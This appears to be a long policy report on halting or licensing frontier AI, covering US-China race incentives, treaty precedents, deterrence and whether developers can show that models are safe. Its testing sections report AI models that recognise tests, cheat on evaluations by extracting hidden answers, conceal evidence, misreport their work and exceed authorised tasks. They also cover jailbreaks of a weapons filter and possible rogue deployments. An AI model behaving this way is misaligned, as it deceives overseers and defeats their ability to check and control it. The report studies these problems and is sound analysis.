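If the other country races, racing is always better by 3, because the danger exists either way. If the other country restrains itself, racing is better only when 10 − 100*p* is more than 6, which means *p* is below 4%. Below 4%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. At a risk of 2%, both would race and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 6 each by restraining themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

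Above 4%, each country would rather restrain if it trusts the other to do the same, but would still race if it expects the other to race. Let *q* be the chance it gives to the other's restraint. Restraining is then worth 6*q* − 100*p*(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) − 100*p*. Restraining is better when

*q* > 3 ÷ (100*p* − 1)

At a risk of 5%, a country has to be more than 75% sure that the other will restrain itself. At 10%, it only has to be 33% sure, and at 25%, about 13%.

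Beliefs about risk therefore matter as much as the risk itself. If American leaders put the risk at 10% and Chinese leaders put it at 2%, China would race and the United States would follow once it realised this, so the less worried government decides the outcome. Two governments that both put the risk at 10% would still race if each thought the other very likely to. A government that wants restraint thus has a reason to share evidence that its own models are dangerous.

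A treaty can also help when the risk is low, because inspections make secret racing less rewarding. Suppose inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a secret racer early enough for the other country to start racing too, so that each gets 3. Racing in secret is then worth 10 − 7*d* − 100*p*. At a risk of 2%, restraint becomes the better choice once *d* is above 29%, so inspectors would not have to catch every secret racer early.

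### What the example leaves out

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the value assigned to winning. If leaders thought that a lone winner would dominate the world permanently, and valued this at 50, they would race against a restrained rival at any risk below 44%. Supporters of a halt would answer that a country can't use a superintelligence that nobody can control, so winning is worth close to nothing and racing alone is never worthwhile. Much of the disagreement about China is over whether the winner could control what it had built.

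The example also assumes that the danger is the same whether one country races or two. A second racer might increase the danger by leaving everyone less time for testing. If joining the race raised the risk by more than 3 percentage points, a country would do better to stay out, even if its rival kept racing. This possibility is a real weakness in the race objection. But leaders in both countries may believe that their own developers are more careful, and conclude that their racing makes the world safer.

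Real governments can also slow down a little, watch what the other does and respond. That usually makes cooperation easier, but it doesn't work if the first country to get superintelligence wins permanently. However, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can gain speed by skimping on safety, and found that the danger can increase when the teams know more about each other's progress. Inspectors who reveal that a rival is close behind might therefore make a government more reckless.

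Finally, a freeze would preserve the American lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months in 2025, and China might refuse an agreement that kept it in second place. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports a similar objection to nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, calling them neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. The United States would give up a race that its president thinks it is winning.

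### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold talks on AI and to report AI incidents to each other. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a first exchange on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Xi then visited Washington, and the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence".

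On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That might help bring their beliefs about the risk closer together. The incident channel is less developed. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), says the two sides also disagree about who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

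Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The only account comes from Bessent, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance. The agreement is broader than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

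The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the dialogue's next exchange was due on 27 November. Public reports do not make clear whether it took place. Trump and Xi may return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expects them to meet for the fourth time in 2026 (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

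None of these steps limits what either country's developers may build. They resemble the first steps in Scher and colleagues' plan, which has officials set up secure channels long before they negotiate limits. But a channel is weak evidence that limits will follow, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons for two more decades.

### What China says it wants

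Chinese officials talk about human control more readily than American ones. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China also wants the United Nations at the centre of any global system, a position a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, headquartered in Shanghai, but Trump rejects any global scheme.

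The rules China considers fair would also prohibit much of current American policy. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should not erect technological barriers or stretch the meaning of national security, according to El Balad's *الصين*. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected when the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A treaty that left those controls on China in place would probably fail for that reason alone.

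Some Chinese experts who advise the government, but don't speak for it, want safety rules without a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters above all, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He would restrict only systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

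Gao's exception is narrow, but scientists from both countries have already supported something close to it. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement in Beijing on red lines for AI. One red line was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. China might therefore be more likely to accept a treaty on uncontrolled self-improvement than a cap on all large training runs, though inspectors would find compliance harder to check.

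The two countries could also agree on what developers must do before they release a model. Gilad Abiri proposes this as the next subject for the US-China AI dialogue in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). China already requires companies to complete a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. It designed that rule largely to control content, but its officials are used to reviewing products before release. If each country enforced its own tests, neither would have to admit foreign inspectors or stop competing in AI. The United States would first need a law requiring such tests, and dangerous models could still cause harm inside the companies that built them.

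### Agreements without the two powers

Other countries have made stronger formal commitments. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Countries that join the treaty must assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether to ban certain uses. The United States signed it that September, under Biden, but China took no part in the negotiations.

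The treaty has large gaps as a way to control frontier AI. It sets no limit on how capable a model may be. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. Each government may choose between applying the treaty's duties to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures".

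In September 2026, a group led by Finland and Norway issued a statement closer to safety regulation, asking developers to test systems before release and admit independent evaluators. It also proposed exploring a new international institution. The Indian Express counts 20 countries and the European Union as supporters, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, while *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) counts 22 countries. The United States, China and India did not sign. The statement is not binding, and UN work on cyberattacks suggests how slowly such efforts can move. Experts began that work in 2004 and agreed in 2015 on 11 norms, which remain voluntary.

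Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, show how a consensus rule can let a handful of opponents stop a large majority. More than 70 countries declared in September that they were willing to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the conference that could have started negotiations agreed only to continue discussions. The institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) blames the requirement that every state agree, though the institute has an interest in this reading because it campaigns for such a treaty.

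The institute's co-founder, Max Tegmark, wants supporters to negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Most countries have joined the resulting treaties, but the United States, China and Russia have not. That approach works when each country's restraint has some value by itself. Without the United States and China, the two leading developers, a treaty against superintelligence would mainly restrain the countries least able to build it.

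### How earlier treaties succeeded and failed

Four earlier treaties give some idea of what persuades governments to accept limits on a dangerous technology.

| Treaty | Why countries joined | How others check | Notable cheating | Main negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Help with civil nuclear power, and fewer nuclear-armed neighbours | International inspections, mainly of declared material | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea | About 3 years, to 1968; in force 1970 |
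| Biological Weapons Convention | Leading powers saw little military value in the weapons | No inspection system | A vast secret Soviet programme | About 3 years, to 1972; in force 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All members give up the weapons; outsiders face trade limits | Routine inspections, and short-notice ones on request | Syria used sarin after joining | About 12 years, to 1993; in force 1997 |
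| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Substitutes, aid for poor countries, and trade limits on outsiders | National reports and measurements of the air | Illegal production of a banned gas in eastern China | About 9 months, to 1987; in force 1989 |

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four. Every country has joined, and together they have phased out nearly all of the chemicals it covers. But countries had unusually good incentives to join. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs even if it acted alone, mainly because of fewer skin cancers, so it was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes. Supporters of a halt argue that narrower AI tools could serve as substitutes for superintelligence, but a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance is unlikely to accept tools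 such as better medical scanners instead.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the other members promised not to build any. A treaty to halt work on superintelligence would require the leading countries to stop as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention did require this, and the United States and Russia destroyed the huge stockpiles they had declared. By then, though, both regarded chemical weapons as much less useful than other arms, and neither the United States nor China sees AI that way.

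The biological weapons treaty is the clearest warning about verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons it had renounced. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Inspection rights are also not enough if nobody uses them. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a visit to a suspected site at short notice, but no government has ever done so, perhaps because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser.

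The CFC-11 that leaked from eastern China was easier to detect than a secret training run would be, because the gas spread through the atmosphere to other countries. Scientists noticed from air samples that emissions had stopped falling as expected, and after they published this in 2018, the Chinese authorities closed illegal producers.

Crises can speed up negotiations. The nuclear powers had discussed a ban on nuclear tests for years before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The following summer, American, British and Soviet negotiators completed a partial ban in less than two weeks. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. An AI crisis might produce a similar compromise, perhaps a ban on only the largest training runs. Such a ban would be easier to check than a broader one, but AI development could continue through smaller runs, as nuclear testing continued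 underground for decades.

### Countries that stay outside

A treaty's members would also have to decide what to do about countries that refuse to join. They could begin with economic sanctions, which have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied 204 cases from the First World War onwards and judged sanctions at least partly successful in about a third of them. The political scientist Robert Pape examined the 40 successes listed in an earlier edition of their work and agreed with only 5. Sanctions tend to work best when the demand is modest and the target depends on the countries imposing them. Those conditions might hold for a small state that allowed one AI company to move there, but they don't hold for China, which supplies critical minerals to American industry and threatened countermeasures over November's chip rule.

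Denying chips to non-members is more promising, because a country can't train a frontier model without them. The ozone and chemical treaties also restricted trade with non-members, which gave those countries a reason to join. But all the countries that control the chip supply would have to take part, including the Netherlands, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based. In late 2026 the Dutch foreign minister opposed an American bill to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, saying that his country should decide its own export controls, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

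If the United States refuses to supply China with chips, China can make its own. Trump acknowledged in November that it would, although Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. Denying China chips could therefore slow it for some time, but also leave it with a supply that would be harder to control under a future treaty. If China joined the treaty, its members could deny chips to almost everyone else.

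Middle powers have a different kind of leverage. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, notes that they could let foreign AI agents into their markets only if the agents met agreed standards. A large enough group of countries could make those standards expensive to ignore. But a developer that wanted to build superintelligence for its own use, or for its government, could do without those customers.

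Scher and colleagues drafted a halting treaty with force as its last resort. Force has a poor record even against weaker countries. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Iraq to begin a larger secret weapons programme. Against a nuclear-armed state, an attack on a data centre could start a war as bad as the disaster it was meant to prevent. The threat of force is credible only against countries that could not retaliate in kind, and those countries are also the easiest to stop by denying them chips.

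### Deterrence in place of a treaty

Some strategists would rely on threats rather than a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI, first by spying and cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. Each country would expect this, so none would try. They consider this a fair description of current relations between the great powers, and want governments to make the standoff more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

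Unlike a treaty, deterrence needs no signatures or inspectors, and it works against countries that would never join one. It also weakens the race objection, because racing alone is worth much less than 10 if a rival can wreck the project before it succeeds.

However, sabotage depends on the same early detection as a treaty, without any right to inspect. Unlike a nuclear explosion, the training run that produces a superintelligence may look from outside like the one before it, so a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Fear of attack would also encourage everyone to hide and protect their data centres. Sabotage may gain little time. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran carried on enriching uranium. An AI company could restart a damaged run from a backup.

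The worst problem with a threat is that it gives the other side no way to show that it has stopped. In the payoff example, countries that fear a catastrophe still race if they don't trust each other, and hidden cyberattacks would be unlikely to build trust. Using deterrence to discover where the limit is would be dangerous, though it may be useful for enforcing a limit that has already been agreed.

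*Treaty-Following AI* suggests a more technical source of trust. Governments would design their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would break a named treaty. Such an agent might, for example, refuse to attack another country's power grid. Other countries would still have to check that a government used only these agents, and an ordinary training run in a hidden data centre would escape the rule.

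### The Senate and executive agreements

If negotiators produced a treaty, ratifying it would take 11 of the 44 Republicans in the new Senate, even with every Democrat in favour. That is difficult, but enough Republicans have backed treaties before. Thirteen voted for the New START nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010, which passed by 71 votes to 26. In 2022, 21 Republicans helped to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that American chemical companies supported. But the Senate rejected a ban on all nuclear tests in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, after critics argued that nobody could verify it properly. A limit on AI training would face the same criticism, and many AI companies would probably oppose it.

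The president is the larger obstacle for now. Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, told the APEC summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. If he changed his mind, the vote might be easier than under a Democrat, because he could win over many Republicans. He has reversed himself on AI before, most clearly when his administration began restricting models it had promised to leave alone.

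An executive agreement would avoid the two-thirds vote. Presidents have often used such agreements for warnings and notifications. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of long-range missiles in advance, and the agreement took effect when they signed it. A similar agreement on AI could set out which incidents each side must report, who answers the incident line, and how large a training run must be before one government has to notify the other. It could also have the two sides exchange test results.

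The president would need a legal basis for collecting this information from companies. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from 1950, to order developers to report large training runs, and a president might use it again. Forbidding a company to train a model would be much harder, because no existing statute clearly allows it. A 1961 law also prevents the government from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether a frontier model is an armament, but the case that it is one would become stronger as armed forces came to depend on such models.

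Congress could approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. With 56 Democrats in favour, the bill would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, though the president would also have to sign it. The same law could bind American companies.

An agreement that rests only on the president's word is easier to make but also easier to abandon. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, returned under Biden and left again under Trump. Chinese leaders who feared another reversal would be less willing to close their own training projects. They would lose less by agreeing to report incidents, because they could stop the day the Americans did.

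## Whether a developer can show that a model is safe

An approval regime works only if developers can produce evidence that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. A developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would keep anyone from using that ability, or that people can trust the model not to misuse it. The evidence for all three claims comes mostly from tests, and even a very large number of tests proves less than one might expect.

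### How many tests it takes

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. A developer whose model passes every test can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

3 ÷ *n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, in a discussion of self-driving cars, that "95% confidence" means a car with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the tested car has a 95% chance of being safe.

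To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs three million tests without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a billion uses would still produce a thousand failures. A thousand wrong answers about train times might be acceptable, but a thousand cases of help with a biological weapon would not be.

Showing that a catastrophe is unlikely takes far more tests. Suppose a regulator would accept a 5% chance that a model causes a catastrophe at some point in a billion uses. The risk per use would have to be below about one in 20 billion, and showing that would take about 60 billion tests without a catastrophe. No developer can do this by counting passed tests. It has to explain why a catastrophe is unlikely and test each step of the explanation, as aircraft engineers do.

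OpenAI tests a new model by taking recent conversations with an older one, removing the last reply and having the new model write another. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI used this method to predict how often its models would misbehave after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were much larger. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and at that rate a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases. OpenAI therefore still relies on deliberate attacks and other targeted tests to look for rare dangers.

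A developer must also consider kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised a way to put an upper bound on the chance that the next session with an AI system brings a new kind of failure. They tested it on records of real coding sessions, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. If the agents had never failed, 30 sessions would have been enough under the 3/*n* rule to show that the chance of any failure was below 10%. Using an AI judge to label most of the sessions cut the number that needed a reliable label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

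### Tests that a model can recognise

These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference only if they know what it is. They point out that if the failure rate could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past tests would provide no information about future ones. But most safety tests cover too few situations, don't represent real use and are recognisable as tests, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's method.

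A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with a customer. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Out of three million clean tests, only 30,000 are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognised every test, the developer would have learned nothing about how it behaves elsewhere. The developer doesn't know which tests the model recognised.

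*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and the research programme LASR Labs, measured how well current models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each commercial family did best in its family.

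Those scores measure how well a model can tell that it is being tested when someone asks. They don't show that it considers this unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. A model could also pretend not to know. But some models raise the subject themselves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

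More realistic tests can be harder for a model to recognize. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 labeled real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time and replayed conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, while it identified traditional tests almost every time. But outside evaluators usually don't have the private conversations needed for replays. When OpenAI used a public collection of conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

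Replayed conversations also rarely give a model the chance to do something terrible, because few customers ask for help with a virus or give an agent unsupervised control of a power grid. Testers have to invent those situations, which are the ones models most easily recognise as tests.

### Whether the model lacks the ability

If a developer can show that a model is unable to do serious harm, the developer doesn't need to know how the model will behave. This is the strongest argument available for weaker models, and researchers have directly tested part of it for biological weapons.

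In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks based on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

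The AI group was somewhat better at growing cells and usually got further through the steps. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

The result is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't show that AI help makes no difference. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were beginners and the models date from mid-2025, so a developer couldn't use this trial to clear a model released in late 2026. A new trial would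 take months, and by then the developer might have a better model.

Tests of software skills are quicker, but they can also give unclear results. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

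| How METR counts the cheating | Length of task the model completes half the time |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR reached it without a reliable measurement of its own.

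A developer can make a stronger case by trying to make its own model dangerous. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still performed worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk. The test is good evidence because anyone who downloaded the model could have done the same. But someone may later find a better way to train the same weights.

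Anthropic could no longer make this argument for Claude Opus 4. It released the model in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

### Whether the safeguards would hold

In early 2025 Anthropic reported on a contest that offered rewards for defeating a new filter against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody found one method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then let the public attack an updated version. Within a week, four people had got past all eight stages, and one of them had used a general method.

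The 3/*n* rule is little help here, because attackers choose their requests, learn from failed attempts and share the ones that work. A filter might block a million ordinary attempts and then let nearly everyone through once someone posts a working method online. A developer's case therefore depends heavily on how quickly it notices and repairs a breach.

The developer also has to contain the model. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to private information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. After July's attack on Hugging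 Face, a company needs stronger evidence that its containment works than it did a year ago.

### Whether people can trust the model

If a model has dangerous abilities and could get around its safeguards, the developer has to argue that it wouldn't try to. Nobody has good enough evidence to support that argument yet, and passing every test may not provide it.

A fall in observed misbehaviour can mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding what it does. OpenAI told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company, including by trying to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because the company would then probably notice something worse. But METR also said that it could become *more* worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

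METR says that traditional tests before release can't show that a model is safe, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check, for example, whether the developer had penalised the model for bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such training may teach a model to stop writing down bad intentions that it still has.

Researchers might also learn something by examining a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple program could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by reading this activity in six models. In other experiments, altering such signals changed how models behaved on safety tests. An evaluator could alter them to make a model treat a test as real use, then see whether it behaves worse. The method needs access to the weights, and nobody has shown that it removes every way a model might recognise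 a test.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests can be much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A few clear failures may be enough to reject a model, but millions of successes would not prove it safe.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less prone to "laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. That improvement may be related to the unauthorised actions,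 since a model that is less willing to give up has more opportunities to overstep its instructions.

The decision is evidence that a developer's own tests can block a commercially important release. OpenAI could see that the new model was worse than the previous one, so it didn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is weaker evidence that companies can be left to judge themselves. OpenAI chose the tests and the pass mark, and it could legally have lowered the mark. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original news report didn't name them. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar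 for models it releases to users. That leaves open what standard it applies to models that only its staff use.

### Who can check the developer's case

Developers have started to publish arguments that resemble safety cases, and outsiders have reviewed a few of them. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the report and broadly agreed with its conclusion, though not with all of its reasoning. METR also advised OpenAI on its risk assessment of gpt-oss-120b.

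Outside reviews are useful because a reviewer may notice a weak step in the safety argument that the company's own staff have stopped questioning. But a reviewer who agrees that a model is safe may be relying on the same flawed tests as the developer.

METR is more independent than a consultant hired by a developer. It doesn't accept payment for assessing risks, although companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It still depends on their cooperation. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. It therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March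 2026)* (2026) asks for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

A government body could have more authority. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and doesn't need companies' money, but it gets access to their models by agreement and can't block a release. The American nuclear regulator, by comparison, had about 2,800 employees in 2024. An AI regulator would have fewer projects to review, but it would have to review them faster and compete with AI companies for the same experts. It would also need a legal right to see incident records, training methods and samples of real conversations, because the model alone doesn't provide enough evidence.

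### Which standards a developer could meet

The standard in the law determines what a developer has to prove. Legislators could set an absolute limit on risk, require benefits to be weighed against risks as the FRONTIER Act does, or choose a comparative standard, which requires a new model to be no more dangerous than models already in use. The table gives a rough judgement of what developers could show in late 2026.

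| Risk | Absolute limit | No worse than existing models | Benefits outweigh the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common faults, such as false reports of completed work | Yes, for faults that occur at least once in 200,000 messages | Yes | Usually |
| Help for novices making biological weapons | Only if the model is clearly too weak to help much | Possibly, with larger trials | Only with guesses about how many people would try |
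| Help with cyberattacks | Not for the most capable models | Partly, by comparing models on the same tasks | Disputed, because defenders also benefit |
| Loss of control | Only if the model is too weak to escape its safeguards | Only for behaviour that the model doesn't hide | No, because nobody can estimate the risk well |

The comparative standard is the easiest to apply, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was close to it. But small increases in risk can add up. If tests can't detect a 20% increase, ten models in a row could each pass while the risk grew to about six times its original level. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with the same early one. A comparison also can't show whether the earlier model was safe enough.

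Weighing benefits against risks works best for common faults, because the regulator can measure how often they occur. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the result depends on assumptions, and the developer has an incentive to choose ones that favour its model.

Opponents of licensing can use these limits to argue that an approval regime would amount to a ban. If a law demands proof that no one can supply, the regulator must refuse every application, and legislators will have halted AI development without openly voting to do so. Supporters can reply that if a developer can't show that its model won't cause a catastrophe, that is a good reason not to release it.

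The first argument is wrong about weaker models, since their developers can often show that they lack the most dangerous abilities. It is largely right about the most capable models if the law sets a strict absolute limit on the risk of loss of control. Fewer models would pass as they improved, so ordinary licensing could gradually become a halt unless the methods for showing safety improved too. If legislators want that outcome, they should say so in the law; otherwise, they would have to state how much risk they will accept from models that haven't been shown to be safe.

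The second argument is strongest for harms that no one can reverse. It is weaker for faults that are individually minor, because a regulator could allow a limited release and learn from it. The developer might serve the model from its own computers to a few thousand customers, report every serious fault and expand only if the rate of faults stayed low. This would produce evidence from real use, which avoids the problem that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. But a limited release would be a reckless way to find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. For those dangers, a regulator would have to decide before release, and the evidence about a model's abilities and containment is incomplete today.

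## How campaigners try to bring such laws about

Few legislators will study safety cases or chip registers unless someone persuades them that frontier AI is dangerous. Campaigners explain the danger to them, ask them to publicly support action, draft laws for them to introduce, and recruit other organisations to back those laws. They also prepare for an incident that makes other legislators willing to vote for a bill.

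That last part follows an idea from political science. John Kingdon argued in 1984 that big policy changes tend to come when people see a problem, someone has a solution ready and politicians have a reason to act, at the same time. These moments are brief, so a group that starts drafting after a disaster may be too late. But nobody can predict when the moment will come, or whose solution legislators will choose.

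### The groups and their money

| Group | What it asks for | Main methods | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence, first at home and then worldwide | Private briefings of legislators | Supporters include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| PauseAI | A worldwide pause in training the most powerful models | Protests and volunteer lobbying | Mostly individual donations and small grants |
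| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international halt | Research, a draft treaty and a popular book | Private donors and grants |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | Open letters, polls and lobbying | Largely a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum |
| Encode | Binding safety rules and protections for children | Sponsoring state and federal bills | Foundations, including the Omidyar Network |
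| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Mandatory federal standards that states may exceed | Lobbying Congress | The law does not require it to name its donors publicly |
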